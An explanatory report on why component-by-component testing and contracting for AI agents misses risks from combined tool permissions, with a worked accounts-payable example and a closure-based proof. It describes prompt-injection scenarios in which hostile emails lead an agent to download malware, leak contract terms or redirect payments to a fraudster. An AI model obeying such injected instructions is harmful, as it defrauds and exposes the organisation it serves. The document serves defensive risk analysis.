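# Why testing an AI agent's parts separately misses the risks of its combined permissions

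## What is bought and tested when an organisation deploys an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a mailbox, querying a database or sending a payment. Organisations use agents for office work like sorting support tickets and processing invoices. They usually buy, test and approve an agent's parts one at a time, often from several suppliers, but the running agent can use all of them together. Its combined permissions are everything it can do with all its tools and credentials, including sequences of calls that nobody tested beforehand. Whether tests of the parts can reveal the risks of the combination depends on how agents work and how organisations buy and accept software.

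### The parts of an agent and the loop that connects them

The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The Australian Signals Directorate's 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a longer list of parts. The list includes the model, external tools, external data sources, memory, planning workflows and the privileges that let the agent act.

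The model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it cannot open a mailbox or move money. Whoever builds the agent writes instructions in ordinary language, describing the job and its limits, and connects the model to tools. Each tool has a short written description, which the model uses to decide when to call it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

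Most tools need a credential, such as a password, key or token, before another system will respond to them. The credential usually carries a permission, the right to act on a system or on data. For example, the invoice-processing agent that Microsoft sells with its Business Central accounting software has its own user identity. Administrators assign it permission sets, and it cannot exceed them, according to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*.

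The agent reads the organisation's own data, such as contracts and ledgers. It also reads untrusted content, which is text or files from people the organisation does not control, including every invoice a supplier emails in. Memory carries information from one step to the next, because a long job seldom fits into the amount of text a model can take in at once.

Human checks are points at which a person must review what the agent has done before it continues. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes how the software blocks a new supplier record created by the agent until a member of staff releases it, commonly after phoning the supplier's finance department to confirm the bank account. The integrator, which is the firm or internal team that connects the model, tools and data into a working agent, often decides where such checks go.

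The loop turns these parts into an agent. Real Python, a site of programming tutorials, describes it as a cycle in which the model reads the goal, reasons about the next step, calls a tool, observes the result and decides again. Suppose an invoice for $4,200 arrives by email:

1. The integrator's software gives the model its goal, its instructions and the descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a request to call the inbox tool.
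3. Ordinary software runs the call, using the agent's credential, and adds the text of the email to what the model has in front of it.
4. The model reads this longer text and requests another call, perhaps to look up the supplier's record.
5. The cycle repeats until the model treats the task as finished or a stopping condition ends the run.

In a conventional accounting program, a programmer fixes the order of operations in advance, and a tester can read that order in the code. In an AI agent, the model instead picks each action from the context of that step. Microsoft publishes an eleven-step flow for its payables agent but adds that the actual flow varies with the clarity of the invoice, the purchase history and any blocking problems. The agent moves through the accounting software's pages much as a clerk would, and if the software rejects an entry, the agent can read the error message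 and try a different entry. This lets it handle fields and forms that its developers never saw. However, two runs on the same invoice may differ, because identical prompts can lead to different actions, as the Australian Signals Directorate points out.

The loop also exposes the agent to prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. This is possible because an email or web page that a tool fetches enters the same stream of text as the user's instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a case in which an attacker puts a malicious prompt into a phishing email to make an email-monitoring agent download malware.

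### How organisations accept software

A buyer of custom software normally begins with a statement of work, the contract document that lists what a supplier will deliver and how the buyer will judge it. *Preparing a quality IT statement of work (SOW)*, from the purchasing manual of Virginia's state IT agency, VITA, asks for the deliverables, the division of labour, the dates, the places and a way to tell when the work is done. The statement does this last part with acceptance criteria, which are conditions the supplier must show it has met before the buyer accepts the work. One criterion might be that the system produces a given report within ten seconds. VITA wants specific criteria for every deliverable, from paper reports to the handover of the final system.

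A buyer uses an acceptance test to decide whether delivered work meets the contract and may go live. Sign-off follows the test and has legal weight. In US government purchasing, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *46.101 Definitions* describes acceptance as the act by which an authorised representative takes ownership of goods or approves services. Under the regulation's *46.501 General*, acceptance acknowledges that the delivery meets the contract's quality and quantity requirements, and a certificate ordinarily records it.

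Payment usually depends on the same signature. Under the UK Government's *Schedule 14 (Testing Procedures)* (2023), part of a model contract for public services, the buyer issues a test certificate when a deliverable satisfies its criteria. Once the deliverables for a milestone have their certificates and the supplier has done the milestone's other tasks, the buyer issues a second certificate, which entitles the supplier to payment. The buyer may accept minor faults up to an agreed number. Even after the buyer issues a certificate, the supplier remains responsible for ensuring that the solution suits the service, and the buyer can still reject the deliverable.

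This procedure suits AI systems with some adjustment. *System Acceptance Testing*, published by FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, recommends that business owners, users, developers, risk managers and security staff agree on the criteria before testing starts. A language model may phrase the same correct answer differently each time, so a test should check that the answer contains or excludes certain information rather than demand an exact match. FINOS also expects buyers to accept a pass rate below 100 per cent. That is sensible for the wording of a chat reply, but much harder to defend when a failure means paying the wrong person. At the end, the business owner signs off together with others such as the head of risk, thereby accepting any limitations the tests revealed.

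Acceptance comes last in a series of tests. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the introductory syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, divides testing into levels by how much of the system each one covers. A payment program can illustrate them:

- **Component testing**, or unit testing, examines one piece in isolation. A developer might feed the function that enforces a payment limit amounts just below the limit, on it and above it.
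- **Integration testing** examines the connections. One kind looks at the interfaces between components, for instance whether the supplier number from the records database reaches the payment function in the right format. Another looks at links to outside systems such as a bank.
- **System testing** examines the behaviour of the complete product, often by running whole tasks from start to finish in an environment that resembles the real one.
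- **Acceptance testing** examines whether the system meets the users' business needs and is ready for deployment. Ideally the intended users carry it out.

For most projects, ISTQB suggests that developers test components and their interfaces, a test team tests the system, and business representatives carry out acceptance testing. In projects that proceed stage by stage, passing one level of testing is often a condition for entering the next. The scheme therefore assumes that somebody will test the assembled product after the component tests.

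Developers seldom test a payment function while it is connected to the live supplier database or the real bank. They isolate it by replacing both with small programs that return answers the developers have chosen. This makes the test quick and repeatable, and if it fails, the fault is almost certainly in the function itself.

In this report, a component of an AI agent is a part that an organisation buys, tests or approves separately, whether a model, a tool, a data source or a credential. This is broader than what programmers usually mean by the word, which is a piece of code. A component test judges one component without the others it will run with. A security team's review of a single email connector is therefore a component test, even if the connector contains thousands of pieces of code that developers have already tested together.

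### An accounts-payable agent with five tools

Consider a manufacturing company that wants an agent for accounts payable, the department that checks and pays suppliers' invoices. The company is imaginary. Its integrator gives the agent five tools:

- **Tool A** reads the inbox to which suppliers send invoices and questions.
- **Tool B** looks up contracts and supplier records.
- **Tool C** edits the bank details in a supplier's record.
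- **Tool D** releases payments of up to $10,000. Larger payments stay with the finance staff.
- **Tool E** sends email, to colleagues and to suppliers.

Every tool has an obvious use. Suppliers write to ask when they will be paid, change banks, and raise price disputes that can only be settled by checking the contract. Without tool C, the agent would have to pass each change of bank to a clerk, and without tool E it could not reply to anyone.

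Products on the market can already do most of this. Microsoft's agent monitors a mailbox, matches each invoice to a supplier and fills in the record of a new supplier, but it produces only drafts and people post the invoices. SAP's *Accounts Payable Assistant* goes further, with an agent that handles payment requests from documents and emails and initiates the payments. SAP also lists verifying and activating supplier bank accounts among the assistant's uses. Neither company describes a tool that can overwrite an existing supplier's bank details, as Tool C can. One of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios involves a similar agent, which handles procurement and has broad access to financial systems, email and contract files.

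Before the launch, the company's managers write down two outcomes the agent must never produce. The first is that confidential contract terms reach an outsider. One supplier's negotiated discount, for example, would be valuable to its competitors and to every other supplier hoping for a better price. The second is that money goes to a fraudster, such as someone posing as a supplier the company has paid for years.

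The company then tests the tools carefully. A tester calls each one directly, using chosen inputs and substitutes for the systems around it.

| Tool | What the component test checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A: reads the supplier inbox | Opens this mailbox and no other; cannot delete messages; copes with damaged attachments | Pass |
| B: looks up contracts and supplier records | Returns the right file for each supplier number; cannot change anything; refuses callers without a valid credential | Pass |
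| C: edits supplier bank details | Changes only the record named in the request; rejects malformed account numbers; logs the old and new details | Pass |
| D: releases payments up to $10,000 | Pays $10,000 and refuses $10,000.01; pays only to the account in the supplier's record; refuses to pay the same invoice twice | Pass |
| E: sends email | Delivers the message unaltered to the address given; sends only from the company's own address; logs every message | Pass |

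These are good tests. They cover accuracy, limits on access and the records an auditor would want, and a tool that failed any of them would be unfit for use with or without an agent. The test of tool D also checks for a protection against fraud, which is that the tool will not pay into an account missing from the supplier's record.

The company also tests its model, and could follow the approach Microsoft reports for its payables agent. Microsoft's testers ran hundreds of invoice scenarios and compared the extracted data, supplier matches and suggested account codes with human reviewers' work. In separate safety tests, they used malicious invoice content and user instructions designed to get around the agent's safeguards. Microsoft's agent only prepares drafts. The imaginary company tests its model on the same kinds of material, with none of the five tools attached, and the model meets the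 agreed thresholds.

The project manager has a valid test pass for the model and for each of its five tools. On launch day, the integrator connects all five tools to the model and supplies the live credentials. The separate tests don't show the company what the agent can do with all five together.

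## How do contracts and sign-off divide an agent into parts?

The imaginary manufacturer had six test passes by launch day but had not tested the assembled agent. This can happen even when no one is careless, because a company that deploys an agent signs documents with several parties, and each signature covers only what that party supplies or controls. The table shows a plausible division for the accounts-payable agent.

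| Part | Main document | Who decides | What the decision leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer's terms and published evaluations | Purchasing and technology staff | The company's own tools and data |
| Each tool | Vendor's terms and security report | A security reviewer | The agent's other tools |
| Each access right | Access request | The owner of the mailbox, supplier database or payment system | Rights on systems that other people own |
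| Connections between the parts | Statement of work | The project manager | Anything missing from the listed deliverables |

### From purchase to launch

Companies often buy AI products as hosted services, on terms written for ordinary software. Under these terms, as described in *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), a guide from the law firm Mayer Brown, the provider runs the software on its own platform and the customer takes responsibility for how people use it. Many providers supply the product "as-is", promising little or nothing about the quality of its work. They may instead promise availability, commonly 99.99 per cent of the time, but an agent could meet that target and still pay the wrong suppliers.

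A model developer's published evaluations give the buyer better evidence of how the model behaves. But the developer ran them before the buyer chose tools A to E, so they cannot show what the model would do with those tools.

Each tool's vendor brings its own terms and security evidence. Mayer Brown notes that a customer's audit rights may stop at a SOC 1 or SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses the vendor's controls. Such a report can support a decision to trust an email connector, but because many customers receive the same one, it can't describe what other permissions a particular customer's agent will have.

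People inside the company grant the agent's access rights. The head of finance might own the payment system and the head of purchasing the contract files, and each can judge a request for their own system. If the requests arrive separately, they might not find out what else the agent can reach. Data can also be checked separately. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on technology standards, tells agencies to confirm the quality, governance and security of their data before an agent project moves beyond early design or experiments.

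The statement of work then covers connecting everything. For example, ServiceNow's *Agentic AI Implementation* (2026) describes how the software company's consultants install its Moveworks assistant for a customer. The smallest package covers one bot with up to eight integrations and plugins, and the largest covers one bot with up to eighteen. The consultants perform "end-to-end integration, platform, and unit testing", so they test connections as well as single pieces. The customer supplies at least ten testers, who run the test cases and sign off before a further period of user testing that lasts up to two weeks.

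During that period, ServiceNow fixes defects in the two most serious of its three grades. Its example of a critical defect is a bot that should file support tickets but cannot. Its example for the next grade is a bot that should add people to a mailing list but lacks access to the list. The lowest grade covers cosmetic changes and requests for new features. In all these cases the bot does too little, and a bot with too much access is hard to fit into any of the grades.

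The customer gives the consultants access to its live tools only after user testing ends, so the users' tests don't cover the bot with its live connections. The consultants then connect the bot to the live systems, both sides verify it there, and the customer approves the launch. That final verification could catch a dangerous combination of permissions, but the service description doesn't specify what it must cover.

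ServiceNow's terms also separate approval from payment, because all orders are "not subject to acceptance". The customer can refuse to launch the bot but can't withhold the fee on the grounds that it failed an acceptance test. These terms are for a standard package, and a large customer negotiating its own contract might get different ones.

The *AI Software Statement of Work and Acceptance Workbook*, a blank template, has more room for requirements that cover the whole agent. It has spaces for unsafe outcomes, automated actions and human approvals beside the space for acceptance thresholds. The manufacturer could enter its two forbidden outcomes there, a leak of contract terms and a payment to a fraudster. A separate part links each milestone to test evidence, a person who signs and a payment. Whether the forbidden outcomes affect payment would depend on what the parties write in these spaces.

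These documents show what some contracts contain, but they are weak evidence of what most companies do. GitLaw's *Launching the Agentic MSA* quotes a collaborator who believes that most AI agent companies still use contract language meant for hosted software, but GitLaw was promoting a replacement contract at the time. *Contracting Services with Intelligence*, by the consultancy Everest Group, lists how to define acceptance criteria among the questions that buyers still face. Neither organization has counted contracts, so the share of agents that go live without being tested as a whole remains unknown.

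### What integrators promise

A promise about the assembled agent would naturally go in the contract with the integrator. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (June 2026), the most detailed account of these contracts, assumes that the company buys its AI tools directly from third parties and that the integrator has permission to work with them. The integrator therefore assembles parts that other firms sold. The parties also tend to sign before they finish the design, when nobody knows the final cost or whether the agent can meet the company's targets.

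Mayer Brown sorts the deals into three structures according to who bears this uncertainty:

- In an "assist" deal, the integrator works at the company's direction, usually for an hourly or daily rate, and commits to no outcome. The company bears the cost of delays and overruns.
- In a "deliver" deal, the integrator produces a defined result for a fixed fee or a series of milestone payments. It charges extra for the risk, and a vague definition of the result can lead to disputes.
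- In a "shared" deal, both sides gain or lose according to measured results. If each second cut from a process is worth $100 a month to the company, the integrator might receive $50 of that for some period.

One project can use several structures, such as "assist" while the parties design the agent and "deliver" while the integrator builds it. The choice of structure affects who has a reason to test the whole agent. Under an "assist" deal, the company itself has to decide to run that test, because the integrator hasn't promised a working result. A "deliver" deal can include the test, but only if the company thinks of it before fixing the price. A "shared" deal that pays for speed gives both sides a reason to remove human checks, because waiting for a clerk to phone a supplier slows the process considerably.

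The integrator's promises about performance fall into at least four kinds, which Mayer Brown recommends keeping separate:

- Implementation commitments cover deliverables, milestones, acceptance criteria, training and launch dates. The integrator might promise to connect all five tools by the end of March.
- Operational commitments cover support, monitoring, uptime and the response to incidents.
- Agent-performance commitments cover how often the agent completes its tasks, passes work to a person, needs its work redone or uses its tools reliably.
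- Business-outcome commitments cover results such as lower costs, fewer errors or a shorter wait between invoice and payment.

Integrators can more easily promise a delivery date than a fall in costs, which also depends on the company's staff, data and decisions. The more a contract promises about business outcomes, the more carefully it has to state its assumptions. But a contract that defines success only by the agent's own performance may leave the company with a working agent that brings it no benefit. Mayer Brown therefore wants the scope of work to start from the business process, including which decisions the agent may make and where people must still review them.

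Testing these promises requires statistics, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next run. Mayer Brown suggests that the parties agree on a set of test cases and on thresholds for accuracy and response time. The manufacturer and its integrator might collect 1,000 past invoices and record the correct treatment of each. They could then require the agent to handle at least 980 correctly, with an average response time below one minute. Tests of business outcomes should continue during normal operations, because a development environment cannot show whether the whole process has improved.

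This is a sound way to measure ordinary work, but the score depends on the cases in the set. A set of 1,000 genuine invoices may include no emails from fraudsters, so the agent could score 99 per cent without anyone learning how it responds to them. Adding such emails would help only if the tested agent also had the tools it will have in use, since a model without tool D cannot send money.

The four kinds of commitment mostly concern how well the agent does its job. Mayer Brown covers what the agent could do under two other headings, governance and security. Under governance, the company decides which data the agent may process, which systems it may enter and what actions it may take. The company and the integrator jointly review material changes to the model, its instructions and its permissions. Security terms might include approval before privileged actions, human review of high-risk actions,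 prompt-injection tests, and least privilege, the rule that an account should have no more access than its job needs.

Segregation of duties, another control on the list, is a rule about combinations. In accounting, it stops one person from carrying out steps that should check each other, such as changing a supplier's bank details and releasing the payment. The manufacturer's agent can do both, with tools C and D. A reviewer would notice this by applying the rule to the agent's full set of permissions, but not by reviewing either tool alone.

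A buyer could make these controls acceptance criteria, but the example acceptance test that Mayer Brown describes sets thresholds only for accuracy and latency. A company that copied this example and left permissions to a separate governance committee could accept and pay for the agent before the committee had reviewed the agent's tools in combination.

An earlier guide from the law firm Mayer Brown recommends that a company buying a finished agent service define a "delegation of authority" in the contract, which states what the provider may and may not do with its agents. An agent might have authority to offer a repair visit but not a refund. The contract would also state when the agent must stop and ask a person, and the provider could guarantee that its agents will stay within these limits. Such a guarantee gives the buyer a claim if an agent oversteps, but it doesn't remove any of the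 access that the agent's tools and credentials provide.

### Who is liable for the combination?

If the agent causes harm, Mayer Brown proposes to "align responsibility with control", so the party with the right and the practical ability to make a decision should generally bear more of its risk. If a company insists on a certain AI provider against the integrator's advice, the integrator can fairly ask for relief when that provider's product fails. If the integrator chose the tools, configured the agent and designed the workflow, the company will expect the integrator to take responsibility for the result, at least for failures that reasonable design or monitoring could have prevented.

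Integrators resist guaranteeing tools they do not control. They prefer the contract to describe their choice of a tool as a recommendation that the company accepted, which shifts responsibility back to the company. One compromise lets the integrator choose freely among tools that meet agreed conditions, such as being named in the contract, being already approved for the company's internal use, or satisfying the company's security, privacy and performance requirements. Any other tool would need the company's consent. This settles who chose each tool, but a reviewer can check each condition one tool at a time, so five acceptable tools would pass even if nobody had considered them as a set.

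The principle is hard to apply because many causes of failure lie partly outside each party's control. Mayer Brown mentions poor company data, undocumented business rules, changes to a third party's model and decisions the company makes after launch. Suppose the manufacturer's agent changes a supplier's bank details after reading a fraudulent email and then pays the fraudster. The company asked for tools C and D, the integrator connected them, and the model treated the email as an instruction. The vendor of the payment tool can show that its product paid the account on record.

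The company probably had the most control over this combination, because it decided which systems the agent could enter. It could still blame the integrator for omitting a human check, and the integrator might reply that the company had rejected one as too slow. To limit such disputes, Mayer Brown wants contracts to list what the integrator needs from the company, such as access to systems, data and expert staff. If the company fails to provide something, the integrator should give prompt notice, carry on with unaffected work and investigate whether that failure caused any missed target.

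Even when fault is clear, the injured party may not recover its full loss. Integration contracts often exclude indirect damages and cap other liability at an amount based on the integrator's fees, with higher caps for some kinds of harm. If the manufacturer's integrator charged $80,000 and its liability was capped at that amount, eight fraudulent payments of $10,000 would reach the cap. Mayer Brown describes AI providers' indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses from certain claims, as typically narrow and full of conditions. Traditional indemnities for intellectual property may not cover an agent's unlawful decisions or breaches of confidentiality.

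### What public rules test

Government and industry testing rules could make up for narrow contracts, and several do apply to a complete system. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) devotes a stage to testing "the whole AI system". According to the standard, an agency may have to install bought components in its own environment before formal testing begins. Agencies must also complete a readiness check of the code, model, data and related components before launch.

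Within this standard, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 30* deals with intended and unintended consequences. Agencies must carry out user acceptance testing and scenario testing, in which a diverse group of users try the system in the settings where they work. These tests cover the whole system, which for an agent should mean the model and its tools running together. However, ordinary users mostly test whether a system helps them do their work, and an accounts clerk would probably not think to hide instructions in an invoice.

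Other parts of the standard cover hostile use. Agencies must test with incorrect or harmful inputs and check the entire system for well-known vulnerabilities. But according to the Digital Transformation Agency, the standard only recommends adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to break security and privacy protections. A harmful sequence of permitted tool calls may not appear on any list of known vulnerabilities, because no single tool in it has a flaw. An agency that did only the mandatory tests might still find such a sequence, depending on which scenarios and inputs the testers chose.

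The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published an addendum for AI agents in June and recommends that agencies use it alongside the original standard. Most of the addendum's evaluation criteria concern single agents, single tools or the link between them. Testers check whether the agent selects the right tool and passes it accurate values, and they measure each tool's cost, speed and consistency. An agent that chooses tool C for a change-of-bank request and enters the correct supplier number would pass the checks on tool selection and accuracy, no matter who wrote the request.

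A broader criterion in the addendum covers the agent's environment, including its systems, data sources, integrations and trust boundaries. Agencies must check that agents act within limits that reduce harmful consequences, and one suggested test method covers data leakage at both the agent and system levels. The Digital Transformation Agency's wording is broad enough to include combined permissions, but the criterion gives no method for finding a dangerous combination, so much depends on how a tester interprets it. A separate recommendation on choosing tools is to give agents only the access they need, with clear permissions and limits.

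FINOS's acceptance-testing control for banks also covers the complete AI system. The test environment should resemble the live one as closely as possible, including its configuration and dependencies. The criteria include accuracy, audit records and least privilege. But checking for least privilege does little to catch risky combinations of permissions. The manufacturer's agent would pass, because it needs each of its five tools for its job. FINOS's worked example is a chatbot that answers questions from a store of documents, and its tests include prompt injection. The chatbot can give a false or improper answer, but unlike the payables agent, it has no payment tool to misuse.

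The newest US federal rule is a standard AI contract clause issued in September 2026 by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies. It took effect on 19 October as an interim policy, and formal rulemaking will follow (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause applies to agentic systems as well as chatbots when they handle government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

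Zava (2026) writes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that this clause lets the government run its own automated benchmarks on the system as government staff use it. Zava points out that a demonstration on a separate copy of the model would be much less informative. The contractor must also make available a summary of the agent's intermediate actions, to the extent that the system records them. Together, these rights would let an agency examine a whole agent in its real configuration.

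However, the government has no duty to use the benchmarks. The subjects Will lists are bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and any other factor the government chooses. Most of those named concern what a model writes, so an agency that wanted to know what its agent could do with a mailbox and a payment system would have to add that question itself.

The June draft and the final version of the clause divide responsibility differently. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) described the draft, whose duties extended to model developers, operators, integrators and service providers. The final version drops the definitions of these roles and instead passes its duties to subcontractors that handle government data, while the main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause. This makes one firm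 responsible across all the parts, although it only has to make "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.

The integrator may be responsible for the agent while another company decides when the agent's model changes. A contractor that replaces a model must make reasonable efforts to give the government at least 30 days to evaluate a major new version, or 15 days for a minor one. If an outside developer withdraws the model, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and try to provide access to the successor, Zava explains.

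Under the general federal rules on inspection and acceptance, officials check whether a delivery meets the contract's requirements, so the unit they judge is whatever the contract lists. If the manufacturer were a federal agency and its contract listed five connectors, an official could correctly accept five connectors, but would have to judge the whole agent if the contract instead listed a payables agent that must never pay an unverified account. Agencies are revising these rules, and the Department of Commerce (2025), for instance, has issued a memorandum on interim departures from the existing text.

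### Why organisations divide the work

One advantage of dividing an agent into parts is that the buyer can pay by milestone. The supplier then earns money before the whole project is complete, and the buyer can stop early if the work is poor. *Agile Work Statements*, a guide for US government buyers, recommends building software in rounds of two to four weeks and agreeing in advance on acceptance conditions for each item. Working software gives the buyer early proof of progress, whereas delays in a long schedule can stay hidden until the buyer has lost its bargaining power.

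Reviews are also divided because reviewers specialize. A security engineer can judge whether a connector protects its credentials but may know little about supplier fraud, while an accountant will know the fraud risks but may be unable to assess a model's evaluation results. Dividing the review gives each of them a question they can answer well, but someone still has to combine the answers.

Approvals of single parts are also easy to reuse. Once the security team has approved an email connector, later projects can use it without another review. Approval of a whole set of tools covers only agents with that same set. A company with a catalogue of 18 tools could assemble 262,143 different sets, too many to approve in advance. But reusing an approval is risky if conditions change between projects. For example, a team might approve the email connector for an agent that announces office events,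 and a later project might give the same connector to an agent that reads confidential contracts.

Finally, narrow responsibilities are easier to price and enforce. A vendor can guarantee that its payment tool blocks any payment above $10,000, because it controls the code that enforces the limit. A guarantee that the whole agent will never pay a fraudster would also depend on the model, the mailbox, the supplier records and the company's staff. The vendor would probably refuse to give one, or charge for risks it couldn't measure or control. An integrator can more easily give some assurance about the assembled agent, but it too will charge more if the company wants a firm commitment before the design is complete.

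## How can tools that are each safe form an unsafe set?

Dividing an agent's review among specialists works only if parts that are safe separately stay safe when connected. Some properties can be checked one part at a time. For example, if five parcels each weigh less than two kilograms, we know their total is less than ten without weighing them together. But some hazards appear only when parts are combined. Mixing household bleach with ammonia-based cleaner, both ordinary products, produces a toxic gas that testing each one separately would not reveal.

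Like the two cleaners, an agent's permissions can be safe separately and unsafe together. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) gives a short proof of this, restating a theorem from a paper earlier the same year. Datalog is a language of if-then rules that database researchers have studied for decades, and the proof uses only a very simple part of it.

### Composition rules and closure

In Spera's framework, a capability is something an agent has or can bring about. Each tool is a capability, and so is anything the agent can achieve by using several tools. A composition rule states that certain capabilities together enable another one. The manufacturer's reviewers might write five rules for their accounts-payable agent:

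| If the agent has | it can also reach |
|---|---|
| Tool A (reads the supplier inbox) | A stranger's instructions in front of the model |
| A stranger's instructions and tool B (looks up contracts) | Contract terms fetched for the stranger |
| Contract terms fetched for the stranger and tool E (sends email) | Forbidden outcome: a leak of contract terms |
| A stranger's instructions and tool C (edits bank details) | The stranger's account number in a supplier's record |
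| The stranger's account number in a supplier's record and tool D (releases payments) | Forbidden outcome: a payment to a fraudster |

These rules describe what could happen. The first one allows for prompt injection, although the model might ignore the stranger's instructions.

The closure of a set of tools is everything the agent can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. For tools A, B and E, a reviewer would work it out like this:

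1. The agent starts with A, B and E.
2. Because the agent has A, the reviewer adds a stranger's instructions.
3. Those instructions and B together add contract terms fetched for the stranger.
4. The fetched terms and E together add the leak.
5. The remaining rules need C or D, so nothing new appears and the reviewer stops.

A set of tools is safe if its closure contains no forbidden outcome. {A, B, E} is therefore unsafe. {B, E} is safe under these rules because none of them applies without A. The reviewer can apply the rules in any order and reach the same closure.

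### The theorem and its proof

Spera's theorem is that safe sets are not closed under union, which means that combining everything in two safe sets can produce an unsafe set. A collection is closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members always gives another member. Odd numbers, for example, are not closed under addition, and a single case such as 3 + 5 = 8 is enough to prove it.

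The proof for safe sets also needs one example. Suppose there are only three capabilities, u, v and f, and f is forbidden. The only rule is that u and v together enable f.

- Starting from u alone, the rule doesn't apply because v is missing. The closure is {u}, which is safe.
- Starting from v alone, the rule doesn't apply because u is missing. The closure is {v}, which is also safe.
- Starting from u and v, the rule applies. The closure is {u, v, f}, which is unsafe.

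Combining two safe sets produced an unsafe one, which proves the theorem. No smaller example would work, because any example needs two harmless capabilities and a third, forbidden one.

The proof depends on rules that need several inputs together. If every rule had only one input, each result would trace back to a single starting tool, and a reviewer who had worked out each tool's closure would already have seen it. In the payment fraud, an email arrives, a record changes and money leaves. Each step uses a different tool, so the fraud needs A, C and D together, even though it may look like a chain of single steps.

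The same reasoning applies when several agents cooperate. If the manufacturer had bought an enquiries agent with tools A and B and a payments agent with tools C, D and E, each agent's set of tools would be safe. But if the manufacturer later let the two agents act on each other's requests, they would jointly hold all five tools, and both forbidden outcomes would become possible.

Spera also shows that adding a capability never makes an unsafe set safe, because it cannot shrink the closure. Every subset of a safe set is therefore safe. In the model, a safeguard works by changing a rule rather than by adding a capability. If a clerk has to approve each change of bank details, the rule for tool C requires that approval as an extra input, which the agent cannot supply by itself. The agent can then hold A, C and D without being able to pay the fraudster, as long as the clerk doesn't approve a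 false request.

### Counting the unsafe sets

Five tools can form 31 non-empty sets. Under the five rules, the leak requires {A, B, E} and the fraud requires {A, C, D}, so any set that contains either group is unsafe.

| Tools in the set | Number of sets | Unsafe sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | None |
| 2 | 10 | None |
| 3 | 10 | 2: ABE, ACD |
| 4 | 5 | 4: ABCD, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE |
| 5 | 1 | 1: ABCDE |
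| Total | 31 | 7 |

The manufacturer tested each of the five tools alone and found nothing wrong. It would also have found nothing wrong if it had tested all ten pairs, but the set it plans to launch is one of the seven unsafe sets.

A minimal unsafe set is a group of tools that together make a forbidden outcome possible, though no smaller part of the group does. The five tools here have two such sets, {A, B, E} and {A, C, D}. Every other unsafe set contains at least one of them, so a reviewer can judge any selection of tools by checking whether it contains either set.

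No individual tool is faulty, so the company restores safety by removing at least one tool from each minimal unsafe set. Both sets contain A, so removing A is enough. If the company keeps A, it must remove B or E to prevent the leak and C or D to prevent the fraud.

### How much work is the checking?

The number of combinations grows quickly. A company with 30 tools has 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three and more than a billion sets of all sizes. A reviewer who spent one minute on each, without a break, would need about seven hours for the pairs, nearly three days for the groups of three and more than 2,000 years for all the sets.

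Before it launches one agent, a company needs only the closure of that agent's set of tools, not the full list. A computer can work out this closure quickly. For each rule, it keeps a count of the inputs still missing. Whenever the agent gains a capability, the computer lowers the count for every rule that uses it. When a count reaches zero, the computer adds that rule's result to the agent's capabilities.

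The work grows roughly in proportion to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m is the number of rules and k is the largest number of inputs to any rule. With 100 capabilities and 200 rules of up to four inputs, that is about 900 steps, which take a computer a tiny fraction of a second.

Spera proves that any correct method must check every input, because two systems might differ only in an input that the method skipped. People who approve access rights one system at a time see only some of the inputs.

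Spera also states that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would mean that no known method is fast in every case. This appears to be a mistake, because Spera's own definitions allow a fast method. To check {A, B, E}, a computer finds the closure of the whole set, then the closure after removing each tool in turn. The whole set is unsafe, while {B, E}, {A, E} and {A, B} are safe, so {A, B, E} is minimal. This takes four closures, and a set of 30 tools would take 31. Removing one tool at a time is enough because every part of a safe set is also safe.

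Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be slow, however, because there may be so many. Suppose a forbidden outcome takes ten steps, and the company has three interchangeable tools for each step. Those 30 tools form 59,049 minimal unsafe sets, one for each way of picking one tool per step.

Choosing the best repair can be hard too. In *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, Gong and Qian studied a similar problem with file access. In their example, a corporation buys a research organisation where Alice supervises Bob and can read his files, but he can't read hers. At the corporation, Diana can read the files of her boss, Charles. After the merger, the corporation might let Charles read Alice's project papers and let Bob read Diana's files. Either link is harmless alone, but together they let Bob reach Alice's files through Diana and Charles.

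Gong and Qian proved that a computer can quickly check whether a given set of links is secure. Finding the largest secure set of links is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. An administrator can add links one at a time and keep each one that causes no breach. This method is fast and always produces a secure system, but it might not find the largest set.

The better choice also depends on what the company wants to keep. In one of Gong and Qian's cases, removing a single link preserves the most links, but removing two others preserves more access overall, because people can reach more files indirectly. The manufacturer faces a similar choice. Removing tool A takes away only one tool, but the agent would no longer see the invoices. Removing C and E takes away two, but the agent can still read invoices, check them against contracts and pay them, while clerks handle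 emails and changes of bank details.

### How much does the theorem prove?

The theorem proves that safe tools can form an unsafe set, but it doesn't estimate how often they do. Spera deliberately made the counterexample as small as possible and accepts that the logic behind it is classical. A critic could fairly add that the conclusion follows almost immediately from the definitions, because if a rule requires two inputs, each may be harmless without the other.

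The theorem is still useful because it rules out the common inference that an agent is safe if each of its tools passed a test. A company needs some further reason to conclude that it is safe, such as evidence that no combination of the agent's tools leads to a forbidden outcome.

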